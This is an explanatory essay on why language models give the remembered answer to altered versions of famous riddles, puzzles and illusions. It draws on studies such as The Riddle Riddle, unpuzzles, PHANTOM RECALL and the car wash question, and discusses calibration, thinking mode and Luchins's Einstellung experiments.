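# Overconfidence on familiar-looking problems: when language models recall an answer instead of reasoning to one

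## What recall, reasoning and confidence mean in a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. These models can solve hard problems, but they can also get an easy one wrong when it closely resembles a famous problem and differs in a detail that matters. The model may then give the famous problem's answer, in the same assured tone it uses when it is right.

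A user asked Mistral AI's chatbot, Le Chat, how an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" could say that he cannot operate on the boy because the boy is his son. The user had already given the answer by calling the surgeon the boy's father. Le Chat replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother, and added a remark about gender bias.

That reply fits an older riddle, in which a father and son are in a car crash and the surgeon who receives the boy says "he's my son". The surgeon is his mother, an answer that over 70 per cent of participants missed in the first of seven studies by Morehouse, Kurdi and colleagues (2022). People get the old riddle wrong because "mother" does not occur to them, whereas Le Chat got the new one wrong because the wording so readily suggests "mother". Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, announced in July 2025 that its researchers had given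 a similarly altered riddle to several other commercial models, and that some still answered "mother".

The *original problem* is the well-known version of such a problem. A *changed problem* is a version altered so that the well-known answer or method is wrong. A *recall error* is a reply to the changed problem that fits the original.

Current models, at least, can reason, so an inability to reason does not explain these errors in them. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),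 he describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The surgeon replies come from older and weaker models, but there was a case that even older models had the ability to reason and did not use it. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes researchers who saw models occasionally give correct answers with complete, correct reasoning, but fail the rest of the time. Since nobody gets a whole argument right by luck, the researchers inferred that the models could reason but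 lacked "proper control over these capabilities".

### Why training favours the familiar ending

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

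Suppose that 1,000 training texts share the surgeon riddle's wording, and that 999 of them end in "mother" while one, an altered version, ends in "father". A model that gave each word a probability of one half would have an average penalty of 0.693. A model that gave "mother" a probability of 0.999 every time, even in the altered version, would have an average penalty of about 0.008. Learning the common ending therefore lowers the penalty by 0.685. Learning to detect the altered word can then lower it by at most the remaining 0.008, so learning the common ending reduces the penalty nearly ninety times as much.

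The same figures can be used to weigh the altered word as evidence. Before the model takes account of that word, the odds are 999 to 1 in favour of "mother". The word divides those odds by however many times more common it is in texts that end in "father" than in texts that end in "mother". If it is 100 times as common, the odds fall to about 10 to 1, and "mother" still has a probability of 91 per cent. It would have to be more than 999 times as common for "father" to become the more likely answer. A person who reads the sentence literally does not need to weigh these odds, because a surgeon who is the boy's father cannot be his mother. Real models do not keep a tally of endings, and they learn about fathers and surgeons from many other texts, so the figures illustrate a pressure towards "mother" but do not predict an error rate.

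In 2023 there was some evidence that this pressure grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reported on a public contest to find tasks that larger models do worse. One winning entry, Memo Trap, has 936 items built on well-known phrases. A typical item asks for a quotation that ends in "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The test compares the probabilities the model gives "heavy" and "fonder". The instruction makes "heavy" clearly the right answer, and human checkers agreed with the answer key on every item they sampled.

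In most families of models, accuracy on Memo Trap fell steadily as the models grew. In the other two, it rose slightly at some sizes but still went from above chance to below it overall. GPT-4, the strongest model with results, scored below chance and below every version of GPT-3. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the trend to a conflict between the text a model learned in training and the text in its prompt. Larger models seem to rely more on what they learned in training.

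I would not read much into Memo Trap for the models of 2026.

The test did not let models work through the problem before answering. Its scoring also has a gap, as the paper acknowledges, because a model might have begun with "fonder" and continued to a longer ending that did finish in "heavy". Larger models do not always do worse. On another task in the same contest, a simple logic exercise, accuracy in most model families fell from near 100 per cent to near zero as the models grew, but GPT-4 then got almost everything right.

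After models learn to predict text, companies train them further by showing them examples of good replies, rewarding replies that people prefer and, increasingly, rewarding correct solutions to problems whose answers a computer can check. This extra training has made models far better at reasoning, but it does not automatically make them less likely to fall back on familiar text. One contest task required models to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake. Larger models did worse, and the decline with size was steeper in some of the model families trained to follow instructions.

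Many current models also have a *thinking mode*, in which the model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Each sentence it writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. If the model writes early on that the surgeon is the boy's father, it becomes much less likely to answer "mother". But the same learned habits produce the written reasoning, which may equally begin by calling the question the classic riddle about gender bias.

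### A remembered answer, a remembered method and a derived answer

*Recall* here means producing an answer or a method learned in training because the prompt (the text the user supplies) resembles the text in which the model learned it. *Reasoning* means deriving the answer from what the problem states, so that the answer changes when a relevant fact changes. Because a model can recall a method as well as an answer, it can produce a reply at three levels.

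At the lowest level, the model reproduces a memorised answer, as with "mother". At the middle level, it applies a memorised method to new material. In another task that McKenzie and colleagues describe, the model must round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, which gives 94000. Some larger models consistently preferred 93786.33, the number rounded to two decimal places. They almost certainly had not memorised an answer for that number, but correctly applied a familiar procedure that was wrong for the task. At the highest level, the model works from the problem as stated and chooses a method because it fits the facts.

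There is no sharp line between the upper two levels, because anyone who derives an answer uses steps learned earlier. A mathematician who uses a standard technique is not making a mistake, but the choice should depend on the facts that make the technique valid.

A correct answer to a well-known problem does not show whether the model recalled the answer, recalled a method or reasoned through the problem. A model can solve the original surgeon riddle because it has memorised "mother", because it has learned to look for a hidden assumption about gender, or because it works through the family relations. High marks on well-known questions cannot distinguish these cases, however many questions are used. Only a changed version of the problem can, because the memorised answer then differs from the one reached by reasoning.

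A *paired test* applies this idea by giving a model two nearly identical versions of a problem and checking whether its answer changes when it should. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), for example, pairs thirty riddles with thirty nearly identical versions that lack the trick. It helps to work out beforehand the *shortcut answer*, the wrong answer that the familiar method would give. A model that rounds the number above to 93786.33 has probably recalled a procedure, while one that answers 95000 has more likely made some other mistake. Success on a changed problem is weaker evidence of reasoning if the change is well known. People have posted altered surgeon riddles online, so a newer model may have learned those answers too.

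### Luchins's water jars

Psychologists studied the same kind of mistake in people long before language models existed. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out a given amount of water with three unmarked jars, A, B and C. The first problems could all be solved by one roundabout method, which was to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, leaving B − A − 2C. The next two were test problems that could be solved by this method or a much shorter one, such as A − C. After those came a problem that only the short method could solve, and then two more test problems. The jar sizes below come from *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness that adapted problems from Luchins.

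| Problem | Jars A, B, C | Goal | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Test, both methods work | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Practised method fails | 14, 39, 8 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Luchins called the effect of the practice *Einstellung*, German for a set attitude. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, reports that one of Luchins's groups, made up of first-year college students, used the roundabout method in 77 per cent of their solutions to the first two test problems. Luchins concluded that habit had deprived them of "a free genuine view of the task". Shulman reasonably objected that the long method takes only a few seconds once a person knows it, and looking for a shorter one might take longer, so sticking with it is hardly irrational.

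That objection doesn't apply to the problem on which the practised method fails, which is the real counterpart of a changed problem. An answer of 9 to that problem would be the shortcut answer. *Increasing Resistance to the Negative Effects of Set* (Chance, 1973) reports that people who have practised the method typically fail the problem, while people who haven't almost always solve it.

Later results were less clear-cut. In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) gave 81 students 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. With no practice, 95 per cent solved the problem on which the old method fails. After five or ten problems everyone solved it, which does not fit the usual account of Luchins's findings. The share dropped to 75 per cent after twenty and 43 per cent after forty. Each group had only about fourteen students,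 so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall trend was statistically significant. It also contradicts Luchins's claim that practice beyond the first problem made no difference.

The trend matters most for language models because a famous riddle has been repeated far more than forty times. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) applied the idea of Einstellung to language models, using puzzles from the quiz show *Only Connect*. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* links the effect to training models to predict common text. But students who pick up a habit in a single sitting and a network whose weights reflect a large part of the internet may make similar mistakes for quite different reasons.

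### Confidence, and noticing that something is wrong

*Confidence* is how sure a model appears, or says it is. Researchers may measure it by judging the tone of the reply, asking the model for the probability that it is right, or asking it to rate the difficulty of the problem. They may also pose the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. These measures can conflict, as when a model states 95 per cent and then gives a different answer on the next attempt. Agreement can also be misleading, because if the wording strongly favours "mother", ten attempts may all produce that answer even if it is wrong.

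*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A model that states 90 per cent confidence on each of ten original problems and gets nine right is well calibrated on those problems. If it states the same confidence on ten changed problems and gets five right, its confidence is 40 percentage points too high.

A model can be well calibrated on average across a broad test and still be seriously overconfident on the few problems that only look familiar. Suppose a test has 990 original problems and 10 changed ones, and the model solves 90 per cent of the originals but only 50 per cent of the changed ones. It gets 896 of the 1,000 problems right, and this 89.6 per cent accuracy almost exactly matches its stated confidence.

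To avoid a recall error, a model has to detect that the familiar answer may not fit and then change its approach. Psychologists call judging one's own thinking *monitoring* and changing course because of that judgement *control*, and the two together make up *metacognition*. A model that points out the unusual wording of the surgeon riddle but still answers "mother" shows some monitoring but no control.

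People can get stuck on a familiar method without noticing. Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, note that many people who have practised one method on water-jar problems declare a problem unsolvable when that method fails, though newcomers solve it quickly. They also describe an experiment in which expert chess players had to find the shortest route to checkmate. The position allowed a familiar five-move sequence and a less familiar three-move one. After finding the five-move sequence, the players said they were looking for something better, but eye tracking showed that they still looked mostly at the squares involved in the solution they had found. If expert players can be wrong about whether they are still searching, a solver's claim to have considered a problem afresh is weak evidence that it has.

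## Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle*, by four researchers at Princeton University, tests whether a model can tell a real riddle from a question that only looks like one. The researchers collected thirty riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick, so that a plain reading gave the answer. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and still rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the changed version, he rides out on Monday, which is the next day.

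The researchers gave all sixty items to nine models, ten times each and in a fresh conversation each time, for a total of 5,400 replies. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked each reply right or wrong and recorded whether it relied on a trick or took the question literally. A person separately marked 240 of the replies and agreed closely with the model's marks. One hundred adults each answered three original riddles and three changed ones on paper.

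The models solved 84.9 per cent of the original riddles but 50.7 per cent of the changed ones. People did better on the changed riddles, solving 80.5 per cent of them and 50.5 per cent of the originals.

In 90.8 per cent of the wrong answers to changed riddles, the model looked for a trick although the riddle no longer had one. The figure covers any trick, including ones that do not come from the original riddle, so it mixes recalled answers with recalled methods. For example, in another original riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, but one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket too. In the changed version, only five people take an egg. A model that still says someone took the basket has recalled the old answer, while one that makes up new wordplay has recalled only the method of looking for wordplay.

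Results varied widely between models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86 per cent of the changed riddles, and no other model reached 60 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most original riddles but the fewest changed ones. The researchers estimate that it relied on a trick in about 78 per cent of its replies to changed riddles, compared with 3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Does memory of the riddle cause the error?

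Accuracy might drop on the changed riddles only because they are worse questions, with confusing wording or answers that a sensible reader would dispute. To test whether memory was the cause, the researchers measured how well each model remembered each original and checked whether that memory predicted its mistakes.

The researchers gave each model the first 40 per cent of the words of an original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. A trial run had shown that the first 20 per cent was often too short to identify the riddle. After 60 per cent, little of the riddle remained except a stock question such as "How is that possible?", which a model could supply without knowing the riddle. The researchers scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by finding the longest series of words that it shared, in the same order, with the real ending. They counted a score of 0.8 or more as nearly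 word for word. All nine models reached that level on a famous riddle whose answer is an echo, but none did on some less common riddles.

| Model | Riddles continued nearly word for word | Originals solved | Changed riddles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
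| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |

The last step was to relate the memory scores to accuracy, riddle by riddle. The results are given as odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. When a model's memory score for a riddle was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary) higher, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, while its odds of solving the changed partner were 0.76 times as high. At the models' average accuracy, these ratios correspond to a rise in success from about 85 to 89 per cent on an original and a fall from about 51 to 44 per cent on its changed partner.

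Remembering the original riddle seems to help a model with that version and hurt it with the changed one. This is much better evidence that the remembered riddle interferes than the drop in accuracy alone. If the changed riddles were simply badly written, models should do worse on them whether or not they remember the originals. If the memory scores just reflected general ability, higher scores should go with better results on both versions. The analysis also allowed for differences in models' overall ability and in the difficulty of the riddles.

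This is still a correlation, because nobody changed what a model had memorised to test the effect on its answers. A model may also be more likely to treat the most familiar riddles as trick questions, and that tendency could cause the errors without the memorised words playing any part.

A model can remember many riddles and still solve the changed versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each continued 43 per cent of the riddles nearly word for word, but one solved 86 per cent of the changed versions and the other 35 per cent. The number of riddles they remember therefore doesn't explain the difference. Newer models don't always do better, either, since GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on the changed riddles than the older GPT-4.1.

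### Objections to the study

The results apply to quick answers, since the prompt asked for an answer and one sentence of explanation, which left the models almost no room to work anything out. According to the paper, none of the models used thinking mode. However, the researchers changed that setting only for Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and left the other eight on their defaults. If any of those defaults allows hidden thinking, it may explain some of the differences between models.

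Some items also have more than one defensible answer. Before the experiment, the researchers publicly registered a strict rule that accepted only the intended answer. While marking, they noticed that other answers sometimes made sense, so their main results use a more permissive rule. For the cowboy who leaves on Monday, for instance, the permissive rule also accepts the explanation that his horse is called Sunday.

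A few items look faulty under either rule. In one original, a sentence about a railroad crossing is followed by the question of whether you can "spell that" without any R's. You can, because the word "that" has no R. The changed version replaces R's with T's, and the answer in the key is no, because "that" contains a T. This answer still relies on the trick, so a model that used the trick would be interpreting the question correctly according to the key.

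Changing the scoring rule after collecting the data is usually a warning sign, but here it narrowed the gap between the original and changed riddles. Under the strict rule, all nine models still did substantially worse on the changed versions. The faulty items are a good reason not to rely on the exact figure of 50.7 per cent, but they can't easily explain why remembering an original riddle predicts failure on its changed version.

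The comparison with people is weaker. The researchers discarded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, whereas the models had probably read many of the riddles in training. Participants also saw originals and changed riddles mixed in one session, so they could notice that some questions had no trick, while the models saw each question on its own. The human scores show that the changed riddles are easy for someone who reads them without the old answer in mind, but not how people who knew the originals by heart would have done.

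The researchers argue that the models are not checking if a particular question needs a trick, whether we call their behavior pattern matching or rational inference. They anticipate the objection that almost every text worded like a riddle has a trick, so expecting one is rational for a system that learned from such texts.

The objection has some force for these questions. It is odd to ask how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday, and a listener might reasonably suspect that the speaker had botched the riddle. But the helpful reply would then be to give the plain answer and mention the riddle it resembles, which the prompt discouraged by insisting on one definitive answer. An expectation should also give way when the text settles the matter, as it does when five people have taken eggs from a basket of six and there is nothing left to explain. A model can evidently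 solve real riddles without seeing tricks everywhere. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best counterexample to the objection, solved 96 per cent of the originals and hardly ever treated the changed versions as trick questions.

### Logic puzzles made trivial

Riddles depend on wordplay, so it is hard to call any answer strictly wrong, but logic puzzles leave less room for dispute. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made each of 97 well-known puzzles trivial with a small edit. They call the results "unpuzzles".

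One of the originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

They can't. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to share one colour, the counts of the other two colours must both reach zero, so those counts must start out equal or differ by a multiple of three. Here the differences are 2, 2 and 4. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, which makes the problem easy. Each purple chameleon meets a yellow one, and all 47 end up maroon.

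OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, correctly said yes to the unpuzzle, but it reused the original puzzle's argument about differences. It showed that the original obstacle was gone and never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could just pair up. Its solution was incomplete, because removing one obstacle does not prove that something is possible. Scoring only final answers will miss cases like this, in which a model recalls a method that happens to give the right answer.

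The models generally did worse on the unpuzzles than on the original puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6 per cent of the originals and 74.2 per cent of the unpuzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8 to 62.9 per cent, and GPT-4o from 75.3 to 19.6 per cent. Human annotators read the solutions from most of the models to see where the errors came from. For 22 of the 39 unpuzzles that o1 got wrong, it gave a solution almost identical to that of the original puzzle.

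Malek and colleagues also checked whether the models could solve these easy problems when they did not look familiar. They rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles, keeping the logic but changing the setting. In one, the chameleons became football fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, they switch to a third team. All nine models did better on the rewritten versions than on the unpuzzles. GPT-4o's score rose from 33 to 52 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 55 to 66, and o3's from 75 to 80.

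This is good evidence that the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused many of the errors, since the reasoning needed was the same. However, AI models drafted the new versions and may have made some of them clearer, even with people checking. o3 also still missed a fifth of the rewritten problems, so not all of its errors come from recall.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same weakness with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The leading models solved nearly all of the originals, but the best of them, o3, solved only 59.7 per cent of the variants.

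In one variant, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and all of them "randomly pick the clockwise direction". Ants all walking clockwise cannot meet head-on, so the probability of a collision is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered three quarters, which is the answer to the original riddle, where each ant picks either direction at random. In that version, the ants avoid a collision in only two of the eight equally likely combinations, when they all go the same way. One model detected the unusual wording but replaced it with the usual one, writing that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The altered phrase is muddled, though, and a human reader might also take it for a mistake.

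Another reply is harder to defend. The familiar puzzle offers a choice between deadly rooms, one of which holds lions that have not eaten for three years and must therefore be dead. The variant changes three years to three days. The model still chose the lions, and it justified the old answer with an invented fact, that three days without food would leave them dead or too weak to be dangerous.

The benchmark's scores probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because some of its answers are debatable. One puzzle asks how a dog crossed a river without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The official answer is that the dog is bald. Under the marking rules a frozen river is wrong, although the paper concedes that it is plausible. (The puzzle does say that the day is hot.)

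### Does thinking first help?

If models make these mistakes because they answer too quickly, thinking mode should help. The evidence is mixed.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared a thinking model with a non-thinking one from each of three companies. OpenAI's o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and missed 3 that GPT-4o solved. The thinking model's advantage was smaller for Google (33 against 18) and Anthropic (37 against 25). However, the two models in each pair also differ in other ways, so thinking may not explain the advantage.

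Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, ran a cleaner comparison by switching thinking mode on and off in the same model. They asked 80 questions, all easy variants of ten well-known puzzles, 16 times each.

| Model | Accuracy with thinking off | Accuracy with thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
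| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |

Turning on thinking made three of the four models much worse and made no difference to the other. One question, for example, adapts Fibonacci's puzzle about a breeding pair of rabbits, but this pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. With thinking off, the model gave that answer. With thinking on, it rejected the plain meaning as trivial, inferred that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and calculated the growing population of the original puzzle.

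Jang and colleagues found the same pattern more generally when they compared each paragraph of a model's working with solutions to the original and changed problems. In wrong answers, the paragraphs grew more like the original problem's solution as the working went on. With longer working, a model therefore sometimes reinterprets an awkward condition until the familiar solution fits, instead of returning to the question.

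I am wary of applying these figures to current models, since they date from May 2025 and rest on only ten puzzles. In a newer study, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning on twenty probability problems with counterintuitive answers. Nearly all of the models did better with step-by-step reasoning. The average score across all sixteen set-ups was 59 per cent, and the best was 84 per cent, from ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking.

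Even so, several models made a recall error on a changed version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three.

In the changed version, two sheep replace the two goats, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which is secretly valuable. The host cannot tell the two sheep apart. He opens a door the contestant did not choose with a sheep behind it, picking at random if there are two such doors, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

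The contestant should now stay. At the start, the chosen door is equally likely to hide the valuable sheep, the ordinary sheep or the car. If it hides the valuable sheep, the host always reveals the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he reveals the ordinary one only half the time. If it hides the ordinary sheep, he cannot reveal it. Once he has revealed the ordinary sheep, the chosen door is therefore twice as likely to hide the valuable sheep as the car, and staying wins two times out of three.

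Several models answered "switch" anyway. The story about a valuable sheep differs considerably from the usual text, so the models probably recognised the type of puzzle and repeated its famous answer without checking whether the reason for it still held.

### Illusions that are not there

None of these puzzle studies includes the models released in the second half of 2026. The most recent evidence on those models comes from research using pictures, where researchers have found a similar error.

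The psychologist Tomer Ullman started this line of work with *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), in which he altered pictures of ten famous illusions so that things really were as they looked. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines appear unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the altered picture, one line really is much longer. The three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, treated most of the altered pictures as illusions. They even did this with some plain control pictures, included only to check that the models could answer simple questions.

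An error like this could also come from poor vision. To separate the two causes, *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested models on matching pictures without the arrowheads or other elements that produce the illusion. Each question was asked in two opposite forms ("are they the same?" and "are they different?"), and a model got credit only if it answered both correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.7 per cent on the classic illusions and 4.5 per cent on versions altered so that the usual answer was wrong. On the matching pictures, the same change lowered its score about half as much, from 96.6 to 52.2 per cent.

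So GPT-5 had some trouble detecting the changes, and the familiar illusions made it far worse at this. An instruction to ignore prior knowledge raised its score on changed size illusions by 64 points, so it could detect more than its earlier answers showed, but the same instruction lowered its score on the originals by 84 points.

The same test gives little sign of recall in Claude Opus 4.1, whose accuracy fell by about 40 points both with and without the illusion. Sun and colleagues interpret this as perception and memory competing, but from these figures alone, the changed pictures may just have been harder to judge. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the changed illusions than on the originals.

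Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested two much newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, in October 2026. Watanabe drew new versions of 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers, with thinking mode off and on. When asked about physical fact, such as which line is actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusion's answer less than 1 per cent of the time. It also spotted real differences of 10 per cent almost every time. On this evidence, Sonnet 5.5 does not just repeat the well-known answer that the lines are equal.

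Both models still got other figures wrong. The Kanizsa triangle is a set of notched discs arranged so that people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the effect, but the models still reported a triangle in 90 to 100 per cent of their answers. They also reported a spiral in a version of the Fraser spiral that no longer looks like one, and movement in two patterns that no longer seem to move. Thinking mode did not help with any of these four figures. In a check before the main test, the summaries of the models' thinking included the name of the illusion and its typical answer before the models replied.

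These questions asked how the picture looked, so a model might have been reporting what people usually say about the famous figure. That would still be a recall error, because the altered picture should not look that way to people. But Watanabe relied on earlier research for this and did not show the new drawings to human viewers.

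## The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all advised him to walk, although he needed to bring the car to have it washed. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

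Four days after the post, the AI company Opper published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026). Wunderlich asked each model to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Eleven chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times, and only five were right every time.

| Right answers out of ten | Number of models | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
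| 8 | 2 | GLM-5 |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how reliable a model is. One that is right 80 per cent of the time has about an 11 per cent chance of answering correctly all ten times. But repeating the question showed that some first-time passes were lucky. Perplexity's model Sonar chose "drive" the first time because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. It gave the same argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk.

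Wunderlich also put the question to 10,000 people through the survey company Rapidata, and 71.5 per cent of them chose "drive". According to the article, this beats 48 of the 53 models, but its own figures show that seven models did better than the people, which leaves 46. Nearly three in ten people made the same mistake as the models, so it isn't unique to models. But the respondents were choosing between two buttons with little reason to stop and think, and the survey can't distinguish those who misunderstood the question from those who hardly read it.

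### Familiar advice and an unstated fact

A model that answers "mother" to an altered surgeon riddle is repeating the ending of a famous text. There was no famous car wash riddle in February 2026, but the models had learned the general advice that walking is better for short trips because it saves fuel and is good for you. That advice is sound for a trip to the bakery. In the car wash question it produces a recall error, in which the models reuse a method from many ordinary questions about short trips rather than the answer from a single text.

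The other difference is that the altered surgeon riddle includes the deciding fact, while the car wash question leaves it out. A model has to work out from the purpose of the trip that the car must come along. Jo connects this with the *frame problem*, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Any description of a situation leaves out countless facts, and a reasoner needs some way of knowing which of them matter.

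Because the fact is unstated, "walk" is arguably not wrong. The car might already be at the car wash. People don't normally ask questions with obvious answers, so a listener might assume that walking is an option for some reason.

The models' explanations seldom fit this charitable reading. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question with the distance changed to 100 metres, and sorted its wrong answers from several versions of the test. About 70 per cent considered only the distance, and another 20 per cent added arguments about fuel or the environment. In the remaining 10 per cent, the model mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One reply in Opper's *10x run results* advises the user to walk there and "then drive your newly cleaned car home", without explaining how the car got there.

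Jo also tried removing the ambiguity about where the car was. Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly in none of 20 attempts without extra information, and in 6 of 20 when the prompt described a user whose Honda Civic was parked in her driveway. So the missing information explains some of the errors, but the model usually ignored the car even when the prompt included its location.

It did not lack the necessary knowledge. After each wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the model given no extra information corrected itself 95 per cent of the time. That follow-up is a strong hint, as Jo admits, but a hint only works on a model that already knows what a car wash is for. (Jo found a prompt that seems to fix the answer without any hint, although it mostly failed inside a longer prompt in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026).)

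### What happens as the distance grows

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the need to have the car at the car wash affects models' answers. They tested seven open models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers can use these weights to calculate the exact probability of each possible next word instead of collecting answers and counting them.

They gave each model the question, started its reply with the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. Their score is

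*s* = ln *p*(walk) − ln *p*(drive)

A positive score means that the model favours walking, and a negative one means that it favours driving. At a score of 2.2, "walk" is about 9 times as probable as "drive", and at 4.9 it is about 134 times as probable. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. The seventh, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six.

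Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where the sensible answer does depend on distance. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its car wash score would stay below zero however near the car wash was, and would not change with distance.

None of the seven graphs was flat. In every model, the preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as the preference for walking to the coffee shop. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that they had exactly the same shape. The car wash curve was just lower, by a roughly constant amount:

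*s*(car wash, distance) ≈ *s*(coffee shop, distance) + *δ*

Here *δ* is a negative number that measures the push towards driving that comes from needing the car. The need for the car therefore works as one consideration among others. It makes "drive" more likely at every distance, but a short enough distance outweighs it.

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
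| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

At 10 metres, needing the car lowers the score by 3.5 in Qwen3-32B and by 3.0 in GPT-OSS-120B, so it has a slightly larger effect in the model that gets the answer wrong. GPT-OSS-120B is right because it barely favours walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its whole curve is lower, so a drop of ordinary size is enough to take its score below zero.

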